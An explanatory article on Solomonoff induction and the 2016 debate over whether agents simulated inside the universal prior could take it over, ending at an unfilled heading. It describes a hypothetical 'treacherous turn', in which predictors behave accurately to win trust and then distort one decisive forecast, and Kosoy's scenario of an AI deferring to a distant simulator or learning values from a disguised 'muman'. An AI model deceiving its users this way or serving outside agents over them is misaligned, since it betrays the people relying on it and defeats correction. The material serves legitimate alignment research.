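# The 2016 forum debate over malign reasoners in the universal prior and benign induction

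## Background: the universal prior and two research programmes in 2016

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964. It takes a sequence of symbols, considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts what comes next. No real computer can carry it out, but theorists have long used it as a model of perfect learning from data. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on the safety of AI systems, argued that agents that exist only inside the programs it considers might take control of this ideal predictor. He then debated the argument, mostly on a small web forum, with researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

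### The universal prior

Bayesian statistics has a rule for revising beliefs from data, but the rule requires a prior probability for each hypothesis and does not supply one. Solomonoff's proposed prior combines two old maxims, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) recount in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simple ones. Solomonoff represented explanations as computer programs and measured their simplicity by their length in bits.

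Fix a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other. It reads its program from one tape and writes its output on another, and it cannot erase what it has written. For a string of data x, the universal prior is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer produce x if their last bit is removed. Otherwise, the sum would count the same program again for every string of useless bits added to its end. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) interprets M(x) as the probability that the machine's output starts with x when its input is random bits. A given 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing at the start of that input.

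Conditioning the prior on the data seen so far turns it into a predictor. The probability that y follows x is M(xy) divided by M(x). Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their original weights. The probability of each value for the next bit is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict that value.

Suppose the data so far are a hundred zeros and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints a hundred zeros and then ones. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the predictor gives another zero a probability of 8/9. If a one appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. The number of programs matters as well as their length, so eight different 13-bit programs that all print a one next would together weigh as much as the 10-bit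 program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists as a separate assumption of the framework that a string deserves more probability when more programs produce it.

Some programs print x and then halt, or run for ever without printing another symbol. Their weight goes to no continuation of x, so the probabilities of the next bit add up to slightly less than one. Solomonoff rescaled them to correct this. Although each program is deterministic, Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a weighted mixture of them can reproduce any computable random process, much as 60 per cent confidence that a cat is behind a door combines two definite possibilities, that it is there and that it is not. One can therefore write the universal prior, up to a constant factor, as a mixture of computable probability distributions, each with weight 2^(−K), where K is the distribution's Kolmogorov complexity,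 the length of the shortest program that computes it.

The definition sets no limit on how long a program runs or what it does before it prints output. A short program might simulate an entire physical world for billions of years and then print bits copied from some location within it. Christiano's argument is about programs of this kind.

### How many errors, and when

The main theorem about the predictor is a bound on its errors. Suppose a computable source generates the bits, possibly with some randomness. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the predictor gives to a zero and the probability that the source gives to it, and square that difference. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states Solomonoff's result for binary data: the expected total of these squares, over an infinite future, is at most

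(ln 2 / 2) × K(source), plus a constant.

The factor is about 0.347, so the total squared error for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe is at most about 347, again up to the constant, however long the sequence is.

The proof works because the true source is one of the hypotheses. Its starting weight is about 2^(−K), so the mixture gives any data at least that fraction of the probability the source gives it. The predictor's total surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened) can therefore exceed the source's by only about K bits. Squared error at each step is at most half the expected excess surprise in natural-logarithm units, which gives the factor of (ln 2)/2.

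When the data contain no randomness, the number of errors is limited, where an error means giving the actual next bit a probability below one half. Each error cuts the probability M assigns to the data by more than half. That probability can never fall below the weight of the true program, which is 2^-10 for a 10-bit program, so the predictor makes at most ten errors in total on a sequence with a program that long.

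This is a strong guarantee, and it leaves two things open that mattered a great deal in 2016.

One limitation is that the theorem bounds the sum of the errors but not when they occur. The errors need not decrease steadily, so it does not follow that they must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the amount of data, as Solomonoff wrote in 2003. Hutter had made this point a month earlier about a standard textbook that contained the same claim. He adds that one cannot say at which steps large deviations occur. Solomonoff gives an example from a version of the theory that deals with questions and answers. Someone asks the system about algebra until its average error is very small, and then switches to linguistics. The theorem still holds, because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, and the theorem therefore allows it a larger total error. But the theorem does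 not protect a user who inferred from the good record in algebra that the next answer would be good too.

The 13-bit program above shows how late errors arise. It agrees with its rival for a hundred steps and then diverges, so data from those steps cannot distinguish the two. In general, a program that copies the true source up to step n and then diverges is roughly K(n) bits longer, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. Round numbers have short descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter note an odd consequence: after a run of n ones, the probability of a zero is about 2^(−K(n)), so the predictor gives a break in the pattern a higher probability after a simple number of observations than after a comparable number with no short description.

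Squared error also weighs every bit alike, whether it concerns tomorrow's drizzle or the safety of a reactor. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) extends the bound to decisions, but assumes that the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1. Even if perfect knowledge of the source would bring no loss, the bound for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe still allows nearly 1,400 rounds of maximal loss. That is an excellent result when losses are small and similar, but close to no guarantee when one unit of loss represents a catastrophe.

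### An ideal that no machine can run

No program can compute the universal prior. Completing the sum would require knowing which programs eventually print the data and which run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can determine this. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards its true value, but one never knows how much is still missing.

Any method that eventually learns every computable pattern must be uncomputable. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) retraces an argument for this that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

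The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In another language, the 13-bit program above might take 10 bits and its rival 13, which would reverse the odds. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, by which switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, since one machine can run a translator for the other. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Neth describes "gruesome" machines on which a run of zeros followed by ones is simpler than zeros for ever, so the prior predicts a one after a long run of zeros.

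Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant, though if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the first m predictions carry no guarantee. They found no comparable limit on the harm for agents that act. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter built on the universal prior, and constructed a machine on which AIXI follows an arbitrary fixed policy. On that machine, AIXI's prior gives high probability to a world where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward for ever. While AIXI follows the policy, it never collects the evidence that would correct this belief.

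Critics object that the universal prior is uncomputable and that it is arbitrary because it depends on the choice of machine. Defenders reply to the first objection that the prior can be approximated by capping program length and running time, and to the second that predictors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. Neth shows that the two replies cannot be used together, because computable approximations built on different machines do not always converge.

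Solomonoff called the universal prior a "gold standard" for induction, and theorists kept using it because the name fits in a precise sense. On any sequence, its total surprise exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant that does not grow with the data. Sterkenburg doubts that this helps anyone who designs learning algorithms. With a suitable choice of machine and caps, any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal, so the advice to approximate it rules nothing out. He is also sceptical of recent attempts to explain the success of deep neural networks by their likeness to Solomonoff induction.

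This seems right as a criticism of the prior as an engineering guide, but the debaters of 2016 wanted only a clean test case from it. Machine learning also searches many candidate models for one that fits the data, usually with some bias towards simplicity. Solomonoff induction is like such a search with unlimited computing power, so if something harmful turns up even there, a shortage of computation can't be the cause. Alignment researchers still work this way. *From SLT to AIT*, a post on how neural networks generalize, extends the error bound to an inductor (a system that takes in a sequence and predicts how it continues) that runs only programs below a set length. Whether conclusions about an uncomputable inductor hold for systems that people can build became a separate dispute.

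### MIRI, Christiano and the forum

MIRI wanted a theory of ideal agents before anyone built a powerful one. It set out this programme in a technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, whose first version dates from 2014. MIRI explained in its summary that, since little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work, the useful work for now was to develop basic concepts and theory. Soares and Fallenstein listed four problems under the heading of highly reliable agents. Two were decision theory and "Vingean reflection", which asks how an agent can justifiably rely on a successor too clever for it to predict. The other two bear directly on Solomonoff's ideal.

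One of these was logical uncertainty. Probability theory handles ignorance about the physical world, but it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In the 2015 talk *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, Fallenstein pointed out that there was not yet a principled framework for uncertainty about the output of a deterministic computation, although any real agent has to cope with it. The other was realistic world-models. Solomonoff's predictor stands outside the sequence it predicts and is too large to fit into any world it considers, whereas a physical agent is part of its world and runs on hardware that the world can alter. MIRI researchers used the name "naturalized induction" for the missing theory of how a reasoner should predict a world that contains it. They saw the universal prior as the best existing answer to an idealized question, and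 its defects as showing where the theory was incomplete. In 2016 MIRI opened a second line of research, on systems built with machine learning, while continuing the first.

Christiano started from training and search, the methods he expected people to use to obtain powerful AI. They would try out enormous numbers of candidate programs or parameter settings and keep whatever scored well. He looked for ways to use those methods so that the resulting system would try to do what its operator wants. This is difficult because the designer chooses the score but not the motives of whatever achieves it. Natural selection, for example, optimized humans for reproduction, yet humans want many other things. Christiano's proposal, later called amplification, used trained systems as components, so he needed to know whether a very capable predictor is safe to use as one. Solomonoff induction is the extreme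 case of such a predictor. Christiano therefore treated it as the limit of a search procedure, while MIRI studied it as an ideal of reasoning.

The two sides already shared a forum. MIRI's *Introducing the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced its public opening on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. According to the forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory and from the group blog LessWrong. Early posts included Christiano's on stable self-improvement and Benja Fallenstein's "Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)". The posts are now available on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

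The forum leaned towards mathematics from the start. Under an early version of its rules, anything that nobody could yet usefully formalize was off topic. In the launch thread on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*, a reader objected that such a rule might discourage the informal work that must precede a formal theory, and encourage "cargo cult formalization" instead. The rule was replaced by a list of welcome subjects, including abstract properties of goal systems and tractable models of self-modifying agents. The later debate suggests the reader had a point, since the argument about the universal prior was largely informal and much of the later disagreement was about steps that nobody had managed to state as theorems.

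In that argument, a system is malign if it actively optimizes for something bad for its user, and benign if it does not, regardless of how competent it is. A weather forecaster that is wrong every other day is benign, while one that is wrong only once, in order to get the user to open a particular door, is malign, even though its total error by Solomonoff's measure is much lower.

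## 2016: Christiano's argument that simulated agents would control the universal prior

Christiano argued that the universal prior may give most of its weight to malign forecasters, which predict correctly until the one occasion when a wrong prediction benefits them. He made this argument in late 2016 in *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, a post on his blog, Ordinary Ideas. The post is informal, and later replies quote it at length to dispute it. LessWrong's index of variations on the argument, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts written between 2018 and 2025.

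Christiano asked readers to imagine that in 2020 someone builds a camera for an AI system and records the camera's output as a string of bits. With unlimited computing power, they condition the universal prior on that string and use the predictions to make decisions with real economic consequences. He expected the result to be "really weird", and thought most people did not appreciate how weird.

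### What it costs to describe a camera

The user hopes that the inductor will settle on the honest hypothesis, a program that runs the laws of physics, finds the camera in the resulting universe and copies out what the camera records. The physics might be short, but finding the camera takes many bits, because nothing in fundamental physics marks out a camera as a natural thing to read from. The program has to specify how the camera works, how it sits in its surroundings, how it moves through space and where in the universe it is. Singling out Earth among the planets takes a fair number of bits, and singling out one sensor on Earth takes many more. Christiano put the total far below the size of existing compression programs, but high enough that a shorter program might exist.

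Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a restatement of the argument, compares programs for a similar task, predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, a second simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning of time. The program for the universe is probably shorter than the program for Earth, since the universe began in a simpler state than Earth is in now, and the universal prior does not penalize a long running time. But the program for the universe must also locate one person's typing in all of space and time, and doing so is likely to be very complicated. The last program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating this one.

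Xu uses an analogy to explain how a program that works by simulating another universe could be shorter than a direct one. In a made-up version of the programming language Python, every character of code has to be typed ten times in a row, except inside quoted text. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type exec once, with each character repeated ten times, and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the designers had built a safety feature into the new language, nearly every short program would bypass it. Similarly, a search for the shortest program that fits the camera's data might find one that works through something the user never had in mind.

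### How few bits it takes to get agents

Christiano suggests that this something is a civilization of "consequentialists", agents that choose their actions to bring about outcomes they prefer, not followers of the ethical theory. Describing such an agent's mind directly might take a very long program, but a program can instead specify a large universe with simple laws and run it for a very long time. Life will probably appear somewhere, and if conditions allow, it will spread until agents control most of that universe. Christiano guessed that Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) with only two to four internal states could produce physical worlds rich enough for this.

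Xu tried to estimate it using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Enthusiasts who compete to write the shortest programs have coded the game in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that would eventually lead to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads bits out of the grid. Adding these to the 6-byte program gives about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

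The size of the starting pattern is the least certain of these figures. A pattern that grows forever needs only ten cells, and in a variant of the game a 12-cell pattern copies itself, but growth and copying fall far short of intelligence, and Xu does not claim expertise. This uncertainty matters less than one might expect, because whoever uses the inductor is also alive, so the honest hypothesis must also specify a universe that can support life. If the two universes take about the same number of bits to specify, the comparison depends on the rest of the two programs.

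### Why the agents would try

Agents inside a program matter to the user only if they try to influence its output, and Christiano thought some would. He used humanity as his example because people can study a civilization from the inside. Nobody can predict exactly what a civilization will do over billions of years, but it is much easier to argue that it has a non-negligible chance of taking some course of action if it has a plausible motive.

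A small probability makes little difference here because weights in the universal prior are compared in bits. Suppose a thousand programs of equal length each simulate a different civilization, and one of those civilizations adopts some odd plan. The program in which the plan goes ahead then has a thousandth of the group's weight, a reduction of about ten bits. Christiano thought the real probability was much higher than one in a thousand, and conceded that the question depends on big-picture disagreements about how civilizations behave.

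In Christiano's argument, the agents discover through physics that their universe follows very simple laws. They know about Solomonoff induction, as humans do, so they realize that a short program generates their universe and that their actions are directly reflected in the universal prior. If someone in another universe uses that prior to make decisions, a civilization that controls the prior also controls those decisions, which gives the agents a motive to influence it. In Xu's example, the user asks the inductor which program to write and run next. The agents might then get the user to write a program that serves their values, or even one that creates the agents in the user's universe.

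No signal travels between the two universes. The agents' actions determine the output of a certain program, which affects the user only because the user has chosen to consult a weighted sum over all programs. Agents who care only about their own surroundings have no reason to try to influence a universe they will never visit, which is one reason the probability of trying is less than one.

### Where the agents would write

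To influence a prediction, the agents have to control the bits that the program prints. The program reads these bits out of its simulated world using a rule called an output channel, which picks out a series of places and times and specifies how to convert what is there into zeros and ones. In a cellular automaton (a grid world like the Game of Life), the rule might record the state of one cell at regular intervals. Xu also mentions rules that report whether a certain pattern is present in a region, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even.

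Christiano argues that the agents can make a good guess at the rule the program around them uses to extract bits from their universe, even though they cannot see it. Once they understand their physics completely, they can list the possible rules and work out how long a description each one needs. The simplest rules get most of the weight. For example, if the universe is a cellular automaton that began with a single live cell, the location of that cell is a natural place to read from. The agents can write the same message in many such places at once and concentrate on the ones they can control most easily. If two channels interfere with each other, the agents can choose between them at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

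Christiano therefore thought that whoever writes the program does not need to tell its inhabitants where to write their output. He also thought the project would use few of the inhabitants' resources, since it involves only a few regions of their universe. He added that those regions might acquire a "pseudo-spiritual significance". The claim that agents can learn anything useful about their own output channel later became one of the most contested steps in the argument.

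Timing is one difficulty for this argument, because the simplest rule for reading output from the Game of Life reads a cell from the first step. The program therefore prints an enormous string before anyone evolves who could interfere. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest hypothesis has the same problem, since it must skip billions of years and begin reading when the camera starts recording. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, so "start reading at step 10^100" has only a slightly longer description than "start reading at step 0". This arguably favours the agents, who can plan for late starting times that are easy to describe, while the camera starts on an arbitrary date.

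A similar worry is that a rule might sample a cell at every time step, faster than any machine in that universe could compute what to write. The agents could compute the message in advance and broadcast it later or, if their physics rules that out, use the simplest channel they can control.

### The anthropic update

Controlling a channel helps the agents only if they write what the user's camera is going to record, because a program keeps its weight only while its output matches the user's data. All possible universes together contain a vast number of cameras and other data sources. If the agents had to pick out the user's camera blindly, they would need at least as many bits as the honest hypothesis does.

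In Christiano's solution, the agents want influence, so they look only for places where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They simulate other universes to find such places and weight each one by how much they care about the result. Then they pick a place at random according to those weights and write out the data they expect the inductor there to receive.

He states the advantage in terms of two distributions. Let p be the universal prior in some particular language. Let q be the distribution of the sequences that people, anywhere, feed into systems that use p to make important decisions, with each sequence weighted by the importance of its decision. The agents imitate q. For sequences x drawn from q, and for any rival distribution r,

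the average of log2(q(x) / r(x)) is at least 0.

No forecast scores better on average than the true frequencies, which is a standard result. By Bayes's rule, the data x multiply the odds of the agents against the rival by q(x)/r(x). So the logarithm of those odds cannot fall, on average, over all the places where people use p for something important.

The guarantee holds on average, not in every case. On data from one particular camera, the honest hypothesis for that camera predicts better than q, because q also spreads its probability over all the other targets. But every spot in the universe from which a program could read has its own honest hypothesis, and almost none of those spots holds a sensor whose data anyone uses for a decision. The honest hypothesis for the camera needs a long description to pick the right spot out of all of them, while the agents choose from a much shorter list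 of sensors that inform decisions.

The anthropic update is what the agents gain by reasoning about which sequences people are likely to feed to an inductor. "Anthropic" refers to inferences that observers draw from their own situation. Here, the agents reason that if anything they do matters outside their universe, it is because someone is using a prior that gives their universe weight.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of language. Program lengths can differ by up to a constant from one universal machine to another, and the agents can exploit this constant. They know which languages give their own universe a short description, so they target only users who chose one of those languages. The honest hypothesis lacks this advantage because it must describe the user's own physics in whatever language the user picked.

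Xu compares this to a trade. No prediction method beats the universal prior across all possible sequences, but the agents want to do well on only some of them. They can give up accuracy in universes that contain no life, or where nobody uses the prior, and gain accuracy in the universes they care about. If one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable language, their predictions gain a factor of a million to a billion in those universes, or 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, they gain another ten bits. Xu offers these figures as guesses, and no one has a way to measure them.

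A rival program could make the anthropic update without simulating agents who might have a motive to deceive. It would sample directly from the sequences that people feed to the universal prior when something important is at stake. Christiano thought such a program would be too long. It would have to define the universal prior in the same language that the prior itself is defined in, and he held that even simple programs of this self-describing kind are far more complicated than the simplest universes. It would also have to define an "important decision". A program that simulates agents needs neither definition, because the agents work out for themselves what the prior is and which decisions matter to them. Much of the argument depends on this comparison, which Christiano supported with intuition and not with a calculation.

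### A bit count with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agents' physics and the user's physics take the same number of bits to specify, so they cancel. The honest hypothesis then needs 150 bits to locate the camera. The agents' hypothesis needs some number of bits for the output channel, plus 7 bits because only 1 per cent of such civilizations try to influence the prior, and 10 bits because the agents choose this camera about once in every thousand attempts.

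| | Channel costs 100 bits | Channel costs 140 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis: locating the camera | 150 | 150 |
| Agents: output channel | 100 | 140 |
| Agents: chance of trying | 7 | 7 |
| Agents: choice of target | 10 | 10 |
| Agents: total | 117 | 157 |
| Result | Agents win by 33 bits | Agents lose by 7 bits |

With a lead of 33 bits, the agents outweigh the honest hypothesis by 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) to one, so they control the inductor's forecasts. With the other channel, whose description is 40 bits (five bytes) longer, the honest hypothesis leads by 128 to one, and the agents can move a forecast by less than one percentage point.

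A longer recording leaves these odds unchanged as long as both programs predict it equally well.

In this example, the anthropic update accounts for the difference between 10 bits and 150. If the agents had to locate the camera in the same way as the honest hypothesis, they would need 100 + 7 + 150 = 257 bits, even with the channel that takes fewer bits, and would lose by 107. The example's assumption about the choice of target also favors them the most. If they divided their attention among 2^60 equally attractive targets instead of about a thousand, they would need 167 bits and lose by 17. With the same channel, they win only if specifying the target takes fewer than 43 bits, which means that this camera must receive at least about one part in nine trillion of their effort.

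Christiano's argument is thus a claim about constants that nobody knows how to calculate. He expected them to favour the agents, partly because the agents can use whichever channel is most convenient, while the honest hypothesis must use the camera, whose makers did not consider how easily a short program could find it.

### The decision that matters

The agents predict as well as they can until they choose to distort a prediction. Christiano described this early accuracy as getting a foot in the door. He supposed that some civilizations would "play it straight" and predict accurately forever, but that most would have an agenda and would eventually distort a prediction to serve it. He called this the "treacherous turn", an established term in AI safety for the moment when a system that has behaved well to gain trust stops doing so.

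Xu argues that the agents' program needs no extra length to predict correctly at first and turn malign later, because nothing in it describes the switch. The program specifies a universe, and the inhabitants come up with the plan to predict well now and exploit the user's trust later. They also work out when to switch by simulating the user's world, so even precise timing adds no length. This is Xu's reply to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly, just as the 13-bit program in the previous section was longer than its rival.

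If the agents give a low probability to what the camera then records, their share of the weight falls. Christiano described them as giving up part of this share to gain influence. Solomonoff's theorem does not rule this out, and the agents may want only one error, which the data would expose only after the user had made the decision.

How far the prediction moves depends on the agents' share and on how many of them want the same thing. In the example with the 33-bit lead, if nine in ten civilizations predicted honestly, the final forecast would be about 90 per cent honest, even though agents produce almost all of it. Civilizations with opposite aims might also cancel each other out and, foreseeing this, not try. Xu doubts that cancellation removes the danger. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe might dominate the others for any given decision. And if a hundred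 civilizations with equal influence wanted different things, they could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each would get a hundredth of the gains on average.

The agents alone must also do the computation, which uses up resources they could put toward other things they value. Simulating other universes accurately enough to find a camera and predict its output would take an immense amount of computation. Xu accepts that some civilizations might decide against the project for this reason, but points out that the amount needed is largely fixed and that the results could be used for a great many targets. If the use of the prior in other universes depended on fine details of their history, the simulations would have to be far more precise and would need even more computation.

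### How sure Christiano was

Christiano thought it clear that agents of this kind make up one component of the universal prior. He did not think the size of that component was obvious, but he believed it was probably the largest, "perhaps by far", whenever someone uses the prior to make a meaningful decision. He found it plausible that, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, the agents start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. He called this share, equivalent to a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits, absurdly high. It leaves little room for competing programs, which have to be about as short. He asked readers to agree only that it was "not totally crazy" to suggest agents would behave this way at all.

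The post left it unclear what follows for practical algorithms. The first replies on the forum took up that question.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry was at least five years old by then. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), also on Ordinary Ideas, discussed attempts to define a person mathematically as the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. According to a machine-written abstract of the post, one hazard was that an agent with far greater resources might simulate the person, understand what the definition was for, and shape the output accordingly.

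*Computation Hazards*, a LessWrong post from around 2012, lists several dangers of running very large computations and thanks Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, among others. One danger is that a predictor might simulate a powerful agent while making a prediction, and that the agent might distort the prediction so that people who acted on it would release the agent. The post mentions Solomonoff induction as a computation that runs every algorithm, including hazardous ones. It does not explain why a program containing such an agent would have enough weight to affect a prediction. Christiano's account of channels and the anthropic update tried to explain this.

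A closer precedent is Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, last edited in March 2016, months before Christiano's post. It considers an AI system that is supposed to work out what its programmers want and has to infer who or what is causing the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of the system that the system would conclude it was probably one of them and that the superintelligence was causing the keystrokes. Yudkowsky expected the attack to work if the system reasons about the causes of its observations, expects distant superintelligences to have both the motive and the kind of decision theory that would lead them to do this, and has goals that depend on what it believes about its environment. He observed that the attack works through the system's own model of the superintelligence, so the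 superintelligence would prefer to be believed without running the simulations. In Christiano's version, the agents can influence even an inductor that mechanically adds up the weights of programs and has no beliefs about distant minds.

The page appeared on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, and at first called the problem "Christiano's Hack". Christiano objected to the name in the comments because he thought the issue had been clear to several people before he wrote about it, and he did not want to be known for it. He supported thinking about strange ways AI could fail, but did not think this one should be the focus for the time being. He sympathized with AI researchers who saw such scenarios as a distraction from more pressing and ordinary failures.

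## First replies on the forum: whether realistic AI systems are exposed

Christiano shared the argument on the forum on 30 November 2016, in a link post with the blunter title *The universal prior is malign*. The longest reply came from Vanessa Kosoy. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes Kosoy as a MIRI research associate and Christiano as a researcher at OpenAI. Kosoy did not dispute that simulated agents could take over the universal prior, but argued that Christiano had understated the problem by confining it to exotic designs that depend on that prior. In Kosoy's view, most realistic AI designs would have the problem too.

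### From an ideal predictor to an ordinary machine

Kosoy began by pointing out that the world is much more complex than any AI inside it. An AI therefore cannot predict events by simulating its surroundings step by step, as Solomonoff's predictor would. It has to reason abstractly, the way a person can expect heavy traffic on a Friday evening without simulating any cars. Kosoy's research at the time dealt with limits of this kind. A paper that MIRI announced that winter developed a theory of reasoners that lack the computing power to solve a problem exactly and so treat its answer as uncertain.

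Kosoy argued that an AI could be exposed even though no real machine could run a program that simulates a civilization for billions of years. An AI that can reason abstractly about its environment can also reason about what a distant civilization would want and do, without running the simulation, and its predictions will resemble those of a system that reasons about the universal prior.

Kosoy called the distant civilization's superintelligence Mu. If the AI has a compelling reason to believe that Mu has strong incentives to simulate it, it seems rational for the AI to believe that it is probably inside Mu's simulation. The thread gives no numbers, but suppose the AI thinks that Mu is running 99 copies of it, each with exactly the original's observations. The AI can't tell from its observations which of the hundred it is, so if it considers them equally likely, it assigns a 99 per cent probability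 to being one of Mu's copies. Since Mu decides what those copies see next, the AI's forecast is almost entirely a forecast of Mu's choices. Kosoy thought that any rational agent, including a fairly rational human, would make decisions as if it believed it was probably in such a simulation.

As in the attack that Yudkowsky described in March 2016, the danger depends on whether the AI comes to believe that a distant superintelligence wants to simulate it. Kosoy stated this as a condition and did not argue in the thread that it would hold. A program that sorts X-ray images never considers the question, but a system capable of original work in cosmology and philosophy, the kind MIRI worried about, might. The claim about "most realistic AI designs" is therefore too broad for the machine learning of 2016, but more plausible for the systems that people hoped or feared would follow it.

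Others on the forum also thought the problem reached beyond Solomonoff induction. A follow-up post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, extended it to sufficiently large convolutional neural networks, a standard design for recognizing images. Kosoy returned to the point years later in a review of Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, arguing that the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that is "cartesian", roughly one that models itself as outside the world and receiving observations from it. By then Kosoy had helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learners whose environment is not among the hypotheses they can consider. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) introduces the theory.

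It is questionable whether this is an attack if a rational human would come to the same belief. Cole Wyeth thought for some time that it was not. Wyeth's intuition, as recounted in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), was that the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, so if it gives significant weight to the possibility of being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should too. Wyeth has since moved partway towards Christiano's view.

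The example of the hundred copies suggests why good reasoning might not be enough. An AI that concludes it is in a simulation is right in 99 cases out of 100. It is wrong in the one case where people outside Mu's simulation depend on what it does.

### Acting as the copy that matters

That asymmetry also suggests a way out through updateless decision theory (UDT), which researchers around LessWrong and MIRI had developed for agents that may have many copies. An agent that follows UDT picks the policy that would have the best overall results if every copy followed it. Under most other decision theories, an agent works out where it probably is and does what is best there. In practice, a UDT agent acts as if it were the copy whose choices have the largest effects. If 99 copies live in simulations that Mu can switch off and one runs a country's power grid, all hundred should act as though they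 were running the grid.

Kosoy agreed that this works for an AI that already knows its utility function, the measure of how good each outcome is. Kosoy added that the AI does not even need the full theory, because ordinary expected utility gives the same answer. Let p be the probability that the AI is in a simulation. Let N be how much better it is to serve the user than to please Mu if the AI is outside, and S how much better it is to please Mu if the AI is inside. The AI should serve the user whenever

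(1 − p) × N > p × S.

If p is 99 per cent, N must be more than 99 times S. Suppose running the grid well is worth 10,000 units and pleasing Mu is worth one. Weighted by probability, these come to 100 and 0.99, so the AI serves the user even though it is nearly sure that there is no grid.

In the thread, Kosoy argued that the hypothesis that the AI is outside a simulation determines the AI's choice, despite its lower probability, as long as utility varies much less under the simulation hypotheses. This condition might fail for an AI that wants as many happy people as possible. Such an AI might believe that Mu, with a whole universe at its disposal, could create far more of them than Earth can hold. S would then be enormous, and the AI would have a reason to do what it thinks Mu wants. The condition is much easier to meet for an AI whose goals concern particular people and places outside the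 simulation. Early in 2017, forum members tried to build a similar weighting by importance into the inductor.

### The muman

Kosoy objected to this escape because the AI does not know the correct utility function to begin with. Nobody knew how to write down everything people care about, so many researchers wanted AI systems to learn it. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches how someone behaves and infers the goals that would explain it. Kosoy argued that Mu would attack whatever process the AI used to discover its utility function.

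The thread's example is a creature Kosoy called a "muman", which has Mu's values and looks and acts human only to take over the learning process. The AI only has to think it may be in a simulation where the apparent human it is learning from is a muman. Mu does not have to send one to Earth.

Suppose an AI spends a year watching a woman run a hospital. On one hypothesis, she is human and wants her patients to recover. On the other, she is a muman who behaves exactly as that human would, so that the AI will adopt her goals and later act on the hidden ones. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the AI has seen, so by Bayes's rule the evidence doesn't change the odds. If the AI initially thought a simulation was likely enough to put the odds at 99 to 1 for the muman, they would still be 99 to 1 after another ten years. The AI in the real hospital has the same observations as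 the simulated copies, so it draws the same conclusion and sets out to promote Mu's values there, even though the woman it is watching is human.

Comparing the stakes no longer helps, because the comparison used a utility function that the AI now has to learn. N is measured by human values and S by Mu's, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. One obvious fix is to rescale each utility function so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. If the AI then has to choose between the best outcome for humans and the best outcome for Mu, and each is the worst by the other's values, the human side has a weight of 0.01 and Mu's side 0.99. Some other scale might favour humans, but the designers would have to choose it without knowing either utility function.

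This was awkward for a line of work that relied on an AI being unsure of its goals. In December 2016 MIRI had pointed its readers to "The Off-Switch Game", in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell showed that an AI's willingness to accept correction is closely tied to its uncertainty about its utility function. In Kosoy's scenario, Mu exploits that same uncertainty. The two results are compatible, because the off-switch paper deals with an AI that is unsure what a real human wants, while Kosoy's case depends on whether there is a real human at all. But a designer who removed the uncertainty to keep Mu out would also remove what made the AI correctable.

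### Christiano's answer

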